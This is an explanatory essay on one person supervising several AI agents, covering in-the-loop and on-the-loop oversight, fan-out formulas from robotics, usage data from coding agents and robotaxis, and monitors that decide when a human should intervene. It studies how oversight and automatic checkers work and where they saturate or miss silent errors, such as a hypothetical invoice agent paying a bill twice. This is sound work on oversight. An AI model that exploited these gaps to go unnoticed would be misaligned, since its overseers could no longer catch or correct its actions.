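# One person overseeing several AI agents, and the pyramid of shrinking human involvement

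## What it means to oversee several agents

Human oversight of AI agents means giving tasks to AI systems that act on their own, watching what they do, and correcting or stopping them when they go wrong. One person can oversee a single agent or several at once. The subject belongs partly to AI safety and partly to an older branch of engineering that studies how people supervise machines.

The manager of a small firm might start three agents on a Monday morning. One fixes a fault in the firm's web shop, one sorts incoming invoices and pays the valid ones, and one drafts replies to customers. By ten o'clock, the software agent has stopped to ask which of two repairs the manager prefers, and a dozen draft replies are waiting for review. A supplier has also sent a reminder about a €4,800 bill that the firm settled last week. The invoice agent treats the reminder as a new invoice and prepares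 to pay it again. Nothing crashes, and on the manager's screen the invoice agent appears to need the least attention of the three.

The case is invented, but products for it exist. Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses* describes agents for professionals and small firms that work within limits a person sets, send an alert when they need approval, and keep a running log. Programmers began overseeing several agents earlier. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer with three coding sessions open, who answers a question from one while the other two continue. Eight of the 14 developers interviewed for the paper said they usually ran three sessions. The researchers sought people with plenty of experience running agents side by side, so the figure describes experienced users rather than developers in general.

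### The basic terms

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and making its own choices on the way. There is no generally agreed definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent simply as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. The choices matter as much as the tools, because people who use agents hand over discretion as well as action, as Passi and Singh explain in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer from the research institute Data Society. The agent decides how to do the task. The manager told the invoice agent to pay valid invoices but never told it how to recognise a duplicate. Passi and Singh call the difference between the request and what the agent ends up doing the "goal-plan-execution gap", and that gap led to the second payment.

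The manager, or overseer, is the person who is responsible for watching one or more agents and can correct or stop them. Someone who receives a weekly list of payments but cannot halt one is not an overseer in this sense, and someone who can stop an agent but has no idea what it has been doing barely qualifies. Passi and Singh argue that stepping in works only when the person knows what the system can and cannot do, can see what it is doing, and has real control over it. They call the oversight nominal when those conditions are missing.

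An intervention is any act by the overseer that changes an agent's course. The manager could correct the invoice agent by telling it that reminders are not invoices, or redirect it to sorting only. The manager could also take over and pay the day's bills by hand, stop the agent, or undo the damage by recalling the transfer. Some of these take much more effort than others, and recalling the transfer may not be possible once the bank has executed the payment.

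In an escalation, an agent or an automatic check hands a decision to a person, as when the software agent asked about the two repairs. An approval prompt is a narrower request for a person's permission to take one specific action, such as "Pay €4,800 to this supplier?" Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 completed turns of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by the reason the agent stopped. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer a choice between approaches, and in 11% to get approval or confirmation. When people interrupted the agent, the most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

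An agent can only escalate cases it marks as uncertain. The invoice agent classified the reminder as an ordinary bill, so it didn't ask the manager about it. An overseer who relies on being asked will miss this kind of error.

### In command, in the loop and on the loop

The word "loop" comes from control engineering, where a system senses its surroundings, acts, senses the result and acts again. Three common phrases describe where a person stands in relation to that cycle. A European Union expert group recommended all three in its 2019 ethics guidelines, and Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* describes them as different degrees of oversight. The €4,800 payment would be handled differently under each.

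A human in command decides whether to use the agent, for what, and within which limits. Suppose a manager has allowed an invoice agent to pay known suppliers up to €5,000. If the agent makes a duplicate payment within that limit, the manager never sees it, but in effect allowed it weeks earlier by setting the limit.

With a human in the loop, the agent prepares the payment, then waits at an approval prompt and sends the money only if the manager approves. The manager can catch the mistake before it costs anything if they check whether the firm has already paid. However, every correct payment has to wait too, including those that arrive while the manager is reading customer replies.

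A human on the loop watches and can step in. When the agent pays a supplier, the payment shows up in a log and the manager can object. Correct payments go out at once, but so do wrong ones unless the manager notices them in time. If the manager doesn't, the firm has to ask the supplier for the money back.

A firm can combine these. The manager may be in command of all three agents, in the loop for payments above €1,000, and on the loop for smaller ones.

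People in the field use these labels differently. At a London conference in September 2026, which the legal news site Mondaq covered, Sagar Shah of the consultancy McKinsey used "human in command" to mean that an agent takes no binding action without sign-off. Shah reserved "in the loop" for a person who shares the decision with the agent and can redirect it during the work. In a policy, "human in command" may therefore mean a person who approves each payment or one who approved the whole scheme months earlier.

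The technology blogger Haldar calls "human in the loop" a cop-out because the phrase doesn't specify what the person is approving. It could be the result, the steps the agent took, its interpretation of the goal, or the evidence it relied on. In the invoice case, the approval prompt might show only the supplier's name and the amount. The manager can check both, find them correct, and click yes without seeing the agent's mistaken assumption that the bill is still unpaid.

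Usage data from Claude Code suggest that people change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. By default, Claude Code requires approval for each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems right, but we can't tell from an interruption rate whether people interrupted at the moments that mattered.

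### Independent agents, teams of agents and automatic checkers

Three agents on a screen can be three separate workers or parts of one machine, and the overseer's job differs accordingly.

Each of the manager's agents has its own task, and none waits for another. Long and colleagues divide the human work of overseeing several agents into coordination and monitoring. Coordination covers splitting up the tasks, deciding which must come first, and keeping agents out of each other's files. Monitoring covers noticing that an agent has finished, stalled, made an error or asked for something, and deciding which one needs attention. Invoices, customer replies and a web shop have little to do with one another, so the manager's work is nearly all monitoring. Three agents editing the same program would need far more coordination.

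In a team, agents divide up one task and pass work to each other, often without the person choosing how the task is divided. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) compares three coding agents with and without the ability for the main agent to create sub-agents as it works. It keeps the model, prompt and time budget the same in both modes, so a difference in results should come from the sub-agents. OpenAI already sells this feature, and describes the "ultra" setting of its GPT-5.6 Sol model as coordinating several agents across parallel workstreams to finish a complex task.

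Agents working as a team can fail in a way that independent agents do not. Suppose the manager connects the invoice agent to the reply agent to give suppliers prompt answers about their bills. The invoice agent reports the second payment as routine, and the reply agent writes to the supplier that the money is on its way. Each message looks fine on its own. Passi and Singh note that failures in such systems can come from the hand-over itself, as when one agent gives another incomplete information. The overseer therefore has to follow the work across agents, not just watch each one separately.

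The third arrangement puts another AI system between the agents and the person. In Claude Code's "auto mode", this system checks every command and asks for human approval only when one looks too dangerous, according to *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post says this is not entirely safe, but neither was the previous situation, in which many people clicked yes to requests mostly without thinking. By October, Anthropic had turned auto mode on by default in Claude Science, a separate product, wherever it was available, according to the company's release notes (2026).

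A checker like this can spare the overseer many prompts, but it also determines what the overseer sees. A check tuned to dangerous actions is unlikely to flag a routine payment to a known supplier, so the duplicate would probably pass. The manager now depends on the checker's judgement as well as the agent's, which is closer to supervised delegation than to watching the work.

### Supervisory control

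In the 1960s, engineers worked on a version of this problem with mechanical arms meant for use under the sea or in space, where sending people was dangerous. Signals to a distant arm arrive late, so an operator who steers every movement has to keep stopping to see what the last one did. The engineers' solution was to give the arm enough automatic decision-making to carry out a short instruction alone, while the operator set the goal and watched. This became known as supervisory control. *Human Control of Remote Computer-Manipulators* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1969), presented at an artificial intelligence conference, is an early paper on it.

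In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a history that dates from the mid-1980s, Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compares the operator to the boss of a human subordinate (Sheridan, 2020). The operator plans, teaches the machine the plan, monitors its execution, detects and diagnoses failures, takes over when necessary, and learns from experience. Sheridan also sets out six stages of development, from a person doing the task by hand to a single person supervising several processes, each with its own computer, sensors and motors. A person managing several AI agents is in the same position as that supervisor, but oversees software instead of robot arms.

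The tasks of Sheridan's supervisor carry over well to overseeing agents, but the assumption that the supervisor knows the machine's procedure does not. Sheridan's supervisor typically gave instructions as explicit rules, such as "if the sensors show this pattern, do that; otherwise do something else." An operator who had written the rules could work out in advance much of what the machine would do. The manager, however, wrote one sentence in plain English, and the agent filled in the rest.

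### Why the question became practical in 2025 and 2026

Running several agents makes sense only if each can work alone for a while, because an agent that needs an answer every minute leaves its overseer no time for a second one. At the start of 2026, most uses of Claude Code were still roughly like this. Anthropic put the median turn, the time between the agent starting and stopping, at about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a developer's experiment in which the company's coding agent built a design tool from an empty project in about 25 hours without interruption.

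In October 2025, LeadDev's *The rise of coding with parallel agents* reported that programming with several agents was becoming more common, and that Anthropic was advertising parallel work as a feature of its new web version of Claude Code.

The best count of how many people run several AI agents at once comes from Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), who analysed use of Codex in the week before June 11, 2026, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. They counted a person as running agents in parallel when work in separate threads overlapped for at least 30 seconds. By that measure, 63.9% of users with individual accounts and 67.4% of those in organisations never had two agents running at once, while more than 10% of users had three or more running at some point each week. At OpenAI, only 10.7% of staff kept to one agent at a time, and 28.6% had five or more running at some point in the week. OpenAI's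 staff know the models well and face no limits on use, so Johnston and colleagues treat them as a possible preview and not as a typical workplace. In Stack Overflow's April survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, *Agents on a leash* (2026), 69% of respondents worked with a single agent, which is close to the figures for Codex users outside OpenAI.

People who run more agents still have to supervise them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 agent-workdays of work for each human workday. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of the heaviest users feel mentally exhausted from trying to follow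 several fast workstreams at once.

A pyramid is an informal picture of where this may lead, with many people doing and checking the work at the base and a few overseers at the top. As agents prove trustworthy, people move from doing the work to overseeing it, and each higher level needs fewer people.

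## How many agents one person can supervise

The number of agents one person can supervise depends mainly on how long each agent can work without help and how long the person takes to help it. In the early 2000s, researchers studying teams of robots turned this into a short formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise without letting the robots' performance drop. The formula is easy to apply to AI agents, but it tends to give numbers that are too high.

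### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with a very simple robot. An operator points it towards a target and turns to other work. The robot drives in a straight line until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits for a new direction.

Neglect time is how long a robot or agent can work acceptably without human attention. Interaction time is how long the overseer needs to get a waiting agent working well again, including finding out what happened, deciding what to do and giving the instruction. According to Olsen and Goodrich, most of this effort is mental, and little of it is typing or steering.

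Neglect time also depends on what the overseer considers acceptable, as Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues explain in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005). A manager who accepts one clumsy customer reply in twenty can leave the reply agent alone for longer than a manager who accepts none.

The formula is:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, the fan-out is 20 / 4 + 1, or 6. The 1 counts the first agent, which works alone while the overseer helps five others, and then needs help again.

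Six agents would need 24 minutes of attention in every 24-minute cycle, leaving this overseer no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Under that limit, the overseer could supervise four agents, which need 16 minutes in every 24.

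### Tests with simulated robots

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with races in which groups of eight people searched mazes for ten targets. Each person had 18 simulated robots, far more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured the average number moving. With robots that stopped at every obstacle, the average was 1.46. With robots that could plan a route around nearby obstacles, it was 5.11, and in mazes with fewer obstacles it rose to 9.09. The controls were the same each time, so the difference came from the robots and the mazes.

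Screen resolution also affected fan-out. When Olsen and Wood lowered it so that people had to scroll to see the whole maze, fan-out for the planning robots fell from 5.11 to 3.97.

Faster robots lowered fan-out because they reached the next obstacle sooner, while people still needed as long to think. Tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89, which means people couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time.

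The same should apply to AI agents that get faster without getting more reliable. If the agents in the example worked twice as fast but still needed help after the same amount of work, their neglect time would fall to 10 minutes and fan-out to 3.5. Total output would stay the same, because a fully occupied overseer could still restart only one agent every four minutes.

Olsen and Wood also found that they had overestimated neglect time when they measured it without a person involved. They had placed robots at random in a maze and timed how long each kept making progress. Users stepped in earlier, because they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot to get around an obstacle. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long the person believes it can. In its experiment, the two most common models overestimated fan-out. Its new model predicts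 a lower fan-out as the person's estimate gets further from the robot's real ability. If agents can work alone for 20 minutes but the overseer checks each one every five, and spends four minutes on each check, the overseer can supervise only about two.

### Waiting time

The basic formula assumes that help arrives the moment an agent needs it. Cummings and Mitchell, who studied people supervising drones, add the time agents spend waiting:

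fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the agents in the example wait four minutes on average before the overseer turns to them, the calculation becomes 20 / (4 + 4) + 1, or 3.5, which rounds down to three agents instead of six. Cummings and Mitchell present this as an upper limit, not a forecast. Waiting time grows as the overseer takes on more agents, so a figure measured with three agents is of little use for estimating the figure for ten.

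Agents sometimes wait because the overseer is busy with another agent. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so requests that arrive together form a queue. If the web shop agent asks its question at 10:00 and the manager is reviewing customer replies until 10:06, the agent waits six minutes. Agents also wait when the overseer is free but hasn't noticed the problem. The same question could go unseen behind another window until 11:00, even though the manager has time to answer it.

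In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, twelve people, most with some flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Including waiting time lowered the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on which version of the software people used.

Even the most automated version had the 36% loss. Its drones armed and fired on their own unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, so the operator was on the loop rather than in it. In another version, the display highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people tried each version, so I wouldn't rely on the exact percentages.

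Developers who ran several agents told Long and colleagues in interviews that they most often missed errors and requests for clarification, both of which needed an immediate response. Some learned that a session had been stuck for a while only when they returned to it.

### Why approving every action does not scale

Ten agents that each make 20 requests an hour produce 200 requests an hour between them, or one every 18 seconds. In those 18 seconds the overseer has to remember what the agent is working on, read what it wants to do, and decide whether that is safe. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, one hour of requests needs 100 minutes of checking.

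At 30 seconds per request, one person working without breaks could keep up with at most six of these agents, or 60 at three seconds per request. The formula doesn't measure how carefully the person reviews each request, and people who see many approval prompts tend to stop reading them. A high number of agents per person may therefore mean only that the person has stopped checking.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents working faster and at a larger scale than people can review. It warns that this can go unnoticed for a long time before anything visibly fails. People cannot solve the problem by reading everything, even with a single agent. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which coding agents produced 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, while an average adult reads about five.

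*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, which found that 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. Some of those limits may reflect caution rather than what the agents could do. Still, an agent that stops every ten steps leaves its overseer little time for other agents.

### Where the formula fails for AI agents

An operator can see when a robot has hit a rock and stopped. But the invoice agent would have made its duplicate payment and carried on with the next bill. Its neglect time ended when it misread the reminder, but an operator reading its log would see hours of work with no sign that it needed help.

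This makes the neglect time of AI agents hard to measure. In OpenAI's Codex example, the agent ran for 25 hours, but it may not have worked acceptably for all of that time. Olsen and Goodrich noticed a small version of this problem with robots, which could move quickly towards a target while heading into a dead end.

If the bookkeeper finds the duplicate payment three weeks later, the waiting time is three weeks. Because waiting time is in the denominator, the formula then gives a fan-out of barely more than one. Even that is too high, because the manager wasn't effectively supervising the one agent. In *Your parallel Agent limit*, software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) lists the worry of never knowing what one agent "might be quietly getting wrong" among the costs of running several.

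Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human attention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. A person with a fixed amount of time for reviews could therefore handle about a third more work from the second system. My guess is that the second system was better at flagging its doubtful answers.

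**Tasks of uneven difficulty.** The formula also assumes that the agents are alike. Crandall and colleagues give a separate test for mixed teams: each agent must be able to work alone for long enough that the overseer can deal with all the others. Suppose the manager's agents have these times:

| Agent | Works alone for | Then needs |
|---|---|---|
| Web shop | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Invoices | 30 minutes | 3 minutes |
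| Customer replies | 8 minutes | 1 minute |

The team fails the test, even though the averages give a fan-out between six and seven and the three agents together would keep the manager busy only about 40% of the time. The web shop and invoice agents can together keep the manager busy for 13 minutes in a row, but the reply agent can't be left for more than eight. The manager would have to interrupt the web shop repair, accept some bad replies, or let the reply agent stand idle.

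**Switching between contexts.** Each time overseers turn to another agent, they have to recall what it was doing and why. Olsen and Goodrich thought this was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots were. They also expected switching to take more effort when there were more robots or the robots had different abilities. Cummings and Mitchell wanted to measure how long people took to reorient themselves, but their software could only record when someone selected a drone, so interaction time included that time.

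Suppose every agent after the first adds half a minute to each interaction, because the overseer has more to keep track of. With six agents, an interaction would take six and a half minutes instead of four, and the overseer would fall behind. The limit would be about four and a half agents. The half minute is invented, but the added difficulty is real. One developer told Long and colleagues about going back to a session and being unable to remember, or even find, the instructions given to the agent there.

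Agents may take over enough routine work to make up for the effort of switching between roles. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a company where one person and four agents took over the work of four different roles. The results fit the prediction that such an arrangement works only when the agents save more effort than the switching adds. This is a single case, though, so it is weak evidence of how often other people could do the same.

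Crandall and colleagues call robots independent when the performance of one doesn't depend on another. AI agents often run on the same model, so they can fail together even when their separate tasks make them look independent. An outage would stop all of them, and an update that makes the model misread dates could affect the invoices, the customer replies and the web shop on the same morning.

If all six agents in the earlier example stop at once, the overseer reaches the last one after 20 minutes, and the average wait is 10 minutes. That average wait reduces fan-out from 6 to 2.4. Silent errors are even harder to handle, because an overseer who compares two agents' answers may take their agreement as confirmation when both have made the same mistake.

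### How many agents people run

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers, most of whom worked with two to four agent sessions at once. Their maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one developer who had handed small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. A developer who runs five or six described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". All 14 said that keeping track of the sessions took real effort.

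Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that shows which agents are running, which have finished and which need an answer, with short summaries of what each has done. Sixteen developers worked on sets of six small programming tasks with and without it. With the dashboard, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and the developers completed 63% more tasks per minute. They said they would be comfortable supervising an average of 4.00 agents in future after using the dashboard, compared with 2.56 after working without it.

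However, they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. This fits the formula quite well, because a dashboard can shorten waiting by showing that an agent is stuck, but the developer still has to understand the code to decide what to do. Each set of tasks took only about 15 minutes, so the test doesn't show whether people could keep this up for a day.

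Programmer Simon Willison was sceptical about parallel agents at first because people have to review the code that agents write. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle* (2025), he calls the speed of that review the natural bottleneck. He took up the practice anyway, and later said of running four agents on four problems, "by 11am I am wiped out for the day".

An engineer at Kilo, a company that makes coding tools, keeps to only two or three agents because the quality of complex work drops quickly without close attention. Kilo's *Are parallel coding agents actually useful, or just Twitter theater?* distinguishes these actively managed agents from background agents that run with little intervention. Someone who says they run 100 agents probably means background agents, so that figure is little evidence of how many a person can supervise closely.

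Some developers still report higher numbers. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes accounts of running three to eight agents at once. One developer saves bigger jobs for times of distraction, and had agents restructuring code in four projects, for one to two hours each, while writing something else. This is a sensible way to raise neglect time, provided the agents can work that long without going wrong.

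Personal limits can also go out of date quickly. An author at Mergify, another company that makes software for programmers, recommended running no more than two agents, then withdrew the advice about two months later. In March, agents had needed constant clarification and approval. Soon, with automatic approval and a clear goal, the author could hand over a whole piece of work and walk away. The author could manage more agents because each needed less attention, as the formula predicts, but we can't tell from the account how many errors went unnoticed.

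*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites several studies outside programming that also found oversight got worse when one operator had to monitor several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure or in cluttered conditions. The research doesn't establish a universal maximum, but two to four agents seems a realistic range at present for demanding work that a person has to understand and review.

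### Mental overload

The fan-out formula doesn't account for the overseer slowing down over the day. Willison's experience suggests that there is a daily limit on supervision as well as an hourly one, and a survey by the Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside found signs of a daily limit in other jobs.

Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 workers at large US companies for *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*. They asked whether people had ever experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their "cognitive capacity". Of those who used AI, 14% said yes, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. ITPro reported that the rate was 26% in marketing and 18% in software development, but about 9% among managers and leaders.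 Participants described a buzzing feeling, difficulty concentrating, slower decisions and headaches.

In *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, Rogelberg (2026) reports for Fortune that work requiring a lot of oversight was associated with 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People who used up to three AI tools said they had become more productive, while those who used four or more reported much lower productivity.

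The survey counted tools, and one tool can run several agents, so it doesn't prove that nobody should run more than three agents. People also judged their own productivity, and those with the most chaotic jobs may use the most tools. I find the survey's results on the type of work more useful. Using AI to replace routine tasks could reduce the strain, while reading and interpreting its output took more effort. Once agents have taken over the routine tasks, overseers spend most of their day reading and interpreting output.

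Many respondents also said they made more small mistakes when they felt this way. An overseer who can manage four agents in the morning may therefore manage only two after lunch, and may not notice that their capacity has dropped.

### What robotaxis add

Robotaxi companies have much higher ratios. Waymo (2026) reported that, as of February 17, about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly one assistant for every 43 cars, although a fleet count can include cars that are parked or charging. Its cars were providing over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 for each hour one assistant was on duty.

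The assistants do much less than the ratio might suggest. Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that they don't drive the cars remotely. In rare cases, some US staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph for a short distance to get out of a traffic lane (Reuters, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). The car contacts an assistant when it meets an ambiguous situation, and the exchange typically lasts seconds, according to the company's letter, quoted in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*. Assistants don't watch the camera feeds for problems. The car can also reject an assistant's suggestion (Interaksyon, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026).

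One assistant can serve many cars if each exchange is short. If exchanges took 30 seconds, an assistant could serve 43 cars as long as each car worked alone for about 21 minutes between requests. The real interval would have to be longer, because this calculation leaves the assistant no spare time. If the assistant needed ten minutes to understand each problem, as a programmer reviewing unfamiliar code might, the interval would have to be much longer.

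The staffing figures alone don't show how often the cars request human help. Senator Markey asked seven companies that question. His office (2026) criticised the industry for a lack of transparency and found that safety practices varied considerably between companies, so we shouldn't apply Waymo's ratio to all of them.

Waymo has 43 cars for each assistant, but the assistants' role is closer to a help desk's than to an overseer's. The cars drive themselves, and the assistants answer their questions but don't look for mistakes in between. A firm could organise its AI agents the same way if their questions were quick to answer and the agents, unlike the invoice agent, could reliably tell when to ask.

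## When human judgement is needed

An overseer should step in when doing so is likely to improve the outcome enough to justify the attention it takes. Many oversight systems use a simpler test and call for a person whenever an agent seems likely to fail. That can send the overseer to an agent they can't help, while a reliable agent makes a decision that should be left to a person.

### Four reasons to involve a person

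In a Business Times article about banks, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB suggests basing escalation on customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. Customer impact and value at risk both concern the size of the harm. Authority belongs on the list too, because for some choices it matters who makes them.

**The harm would be large.** The web shop agent could break the checkout page while fixing something else. If the shop takes €300 an hour, it would lose over €14,000 in sales if the checkout stayed broken for a weekend. That risk justifies having the manager check the new version before it goes live, even if the agent rarely makes such mistakes. Clumsy sentences in customer replies do too little harm to justify the same check.

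**Nobody can undo the action.** The firm can restore the old checkout page within a minute of someone noticing the problem, but it can't take back an email that gives one customer another customer's home address. Even if the email costs less than the broken checkout, the manager can prevent the harm only before the agent sends it. According to the marketing newsletter chiefmartec, the easier a mistake is to detect and undo, the less a person needs to be involved in each action. Detecting a mistake matters as much as being able to undo it; a bank, for example, can stop a transfer only if someone notices the mistake in time.

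**The agent is unsure.** If the reply agent can't tell whether a customer wants a refund or a replacement, it should ask its overseer. But uncertainty alone is a weak reason to ask. An agent that can't choose between "Dear" and "Hello" should just pick one, because the choice is trivial.

**The choice belongs to someone else.** Suppose a customer asks for a refund two days after the 30-day limit because of a death in the family. The reply agent has applied the refund policy correctly in 999 of its last 1,000 cases, and it correctly concludes that this customer isn't entitled to a refund. It should still ask the manager, because whether to make an exception depends on how the manager wants to treat customers, and the policy doesn't settle that. Anthropic similarly distinguishes gaps that an agent can fill by looking something up from questions of preference or intent that only the user can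 settle.

A good enough agent might predict the manager's answer, but a correct prediction doesn't give it the right to decide without the manager's permission. If the manager has allowed exceptions up to €50, for example, the agent is carrying out a choice the manager has already made. Pan also accepts that a bank may need a human checkpoint for accountability even if the reviewer rarely changes anything.

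### The value of intervening

Harm, reversibility and uncertainty all feed into one calculation. A person should intervene when:

expected loss if the agent continues − expected loss after intervening > cost of the attention

The expected loss is the chance of failure multiplied by the loss it would cause. This formula doesn't account for whether an agent has the authority to make a decision. It makes more sense for a firm to list the decisions that always need a person than to count each unauthorised decision as a loss, because any figure for that loss would be arbitrary.

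Suppose the web shop agent and the invoice agent both run into trouble at 10:00. A failure by either would cost €1,000, and the manager's time costs €1 a minute. The web shop agent will probably fail, but half an hour of help would barely change its chances because the fault is in a payment company's software, which the manager can't see. The invoice agent will probably succeed, but the manager can settle its one doubtful bill in three minutes by checking the bank statement.

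| | Web shop agent | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure without help | 60% | 25% |
| Chance of failure with help | 55% | 2% |
| Expected loss without help | €600 | €250 |
| Expected loss with help | €550 | €20 |
| Loss avoided | €50 | €230 |
| Cost of attention | €30 | €3 |

The manager should help the invoice agent first, because three minutes spent on it would avoid €230 of expected loss, even though the web shop agent is more likely to fail.

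On its own, the web shop agent also passes the test, since €50 is more than €30. But if the invoice agent is due to pay the bill at 10:05, helping the web shop agent first costs €30 of time plus the €227 the manager could have gained from the invoice check. The cost of attention therefore includes the losses from making other agents wait. If the payment could wait until the evening, the manager could help both, and the order would hardly matter.

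Human oversight can be the largest cost of running an agent. Pan cites a McKinsey estimate that it made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, while using the AI model made up 20% to 25%.

**When help does harm.** Intervening can also make failure more likely. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, work out when this happens. Let p be the share of tasks that an agent would fail without intervention. Let r be the share of those failures that intervening rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. Intervening then changes the success rate by:

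p × r − (1 − p) × d

Interventions raise the success rate only when p > d / (r + d), where p is the agent's chance of failing without intervention, r is the share of failures that interventions rescue, and d is the share of successes they ruin. If interventions rescue 40% of failures but ruin 10% of successes, they help only when the agent would otherwise fail more than 20% of the time.

Vasudev and colleagues trained a small language model to predict from an agent's work so far whether the agent would fail. It rated a failing run as riskier than a successful one about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning. On a question-answering test, these interventions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%. Another agent's success rate fell by at most four percentage points.

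The results were better on simulated household tasks, which the agents nearly always failed. In a trial with 50 tasks, intervening rescued about 12% of failures and ruined about 56% of successes, so it would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and in the full test intervening raised its success rate by up to 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a small trial like this before switching on automatic intervention.

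A person who understands the task should rescue more runs than an automatic warning and ruin fewer. But human interventions also help overall only if they rescue more runs than they ruin, and an overseer who half understands the problem can turn a success into a failure by correcting an agent that is doing well.

### Why predicting failure isn't enough

A monitor is a program that watches an agent's work and raises an alarm. Most monitors estimate how likely the agent is to fail, which covers only the first term of the rule. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the second term matters.

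If a person took over at step 12, ordinary records can't show what the agent would have done alone. Zhang and colleagues got around this problem with ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks that they could replay exactly. They ran an agent up to a certain step, then tried every option from there: let the agent continue, hand the task to an expert program, or quit. They scored each result, subtracting penalties for the steps and the hand-over, and counted quitting as zero. A controller's "regret" was the difference between the score of its choice and the score of the best option.

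They then trained two controllers that differed only in what they learned to predict. The one that predicted failure had an average regret of 0.51, compared with 0.09 for the one that predicted how well the hand-over would turn out.

When the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over to the expert was the best option 46% of the time and quitting was best 48% of the time. Quitting was best when the expert couldn't save the task either, or when the task wasn't worth the help it would have needed. A risk score doesn't distinguish these cases from the ones the expert should take over, so a controller that uses only the score will either waste help on tasks it should quit or abandon tasks worth saving.

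More accurate probabilities don't solve this. Zhang and colleagues adjusted one set of confidence scores to match the real failure rates, reducing the average error from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. The adjustment left the cases in the same order, so the rescuable and hopeless cases were still mixed together.

In another test, on 300 new tasks, the stronger model GPT-5.4 took over when a controller asked for help. The controller that used predicted failure handed over 48% of tasks, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. The controller trained on the results of intervening handed over only 35%, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. Handing over every task gave a success rate of 40%, so handing over more tasks did not necessarily lead to more successes.

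The advantage was much smaller on two tests of reasoning, where the only help was the same model checking its own answer. The helper was never a person, and the agents ran on small models. The result still matters for human overseers, because a person's time is also wasted on a task that nobody can rescue. A firm would find the same evidence harder to collect, because it can't pay a supplier twice to see what happens, so it would have to test its agents on copies of its systems.

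Two other papers question how researchers evaluate monitors. A monitor can look accurate just by recognising hard tasks, so *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines how much of its accuracy remains when it has to tell good runs from bad ones on the same task with the same model. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) argues that the cause of a failure determines the remedy, so researchers should judge an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the problem. Restarting may help after an unlucky run, but is unlikely to if the task is too hard for the model.

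### Limiting false alarms

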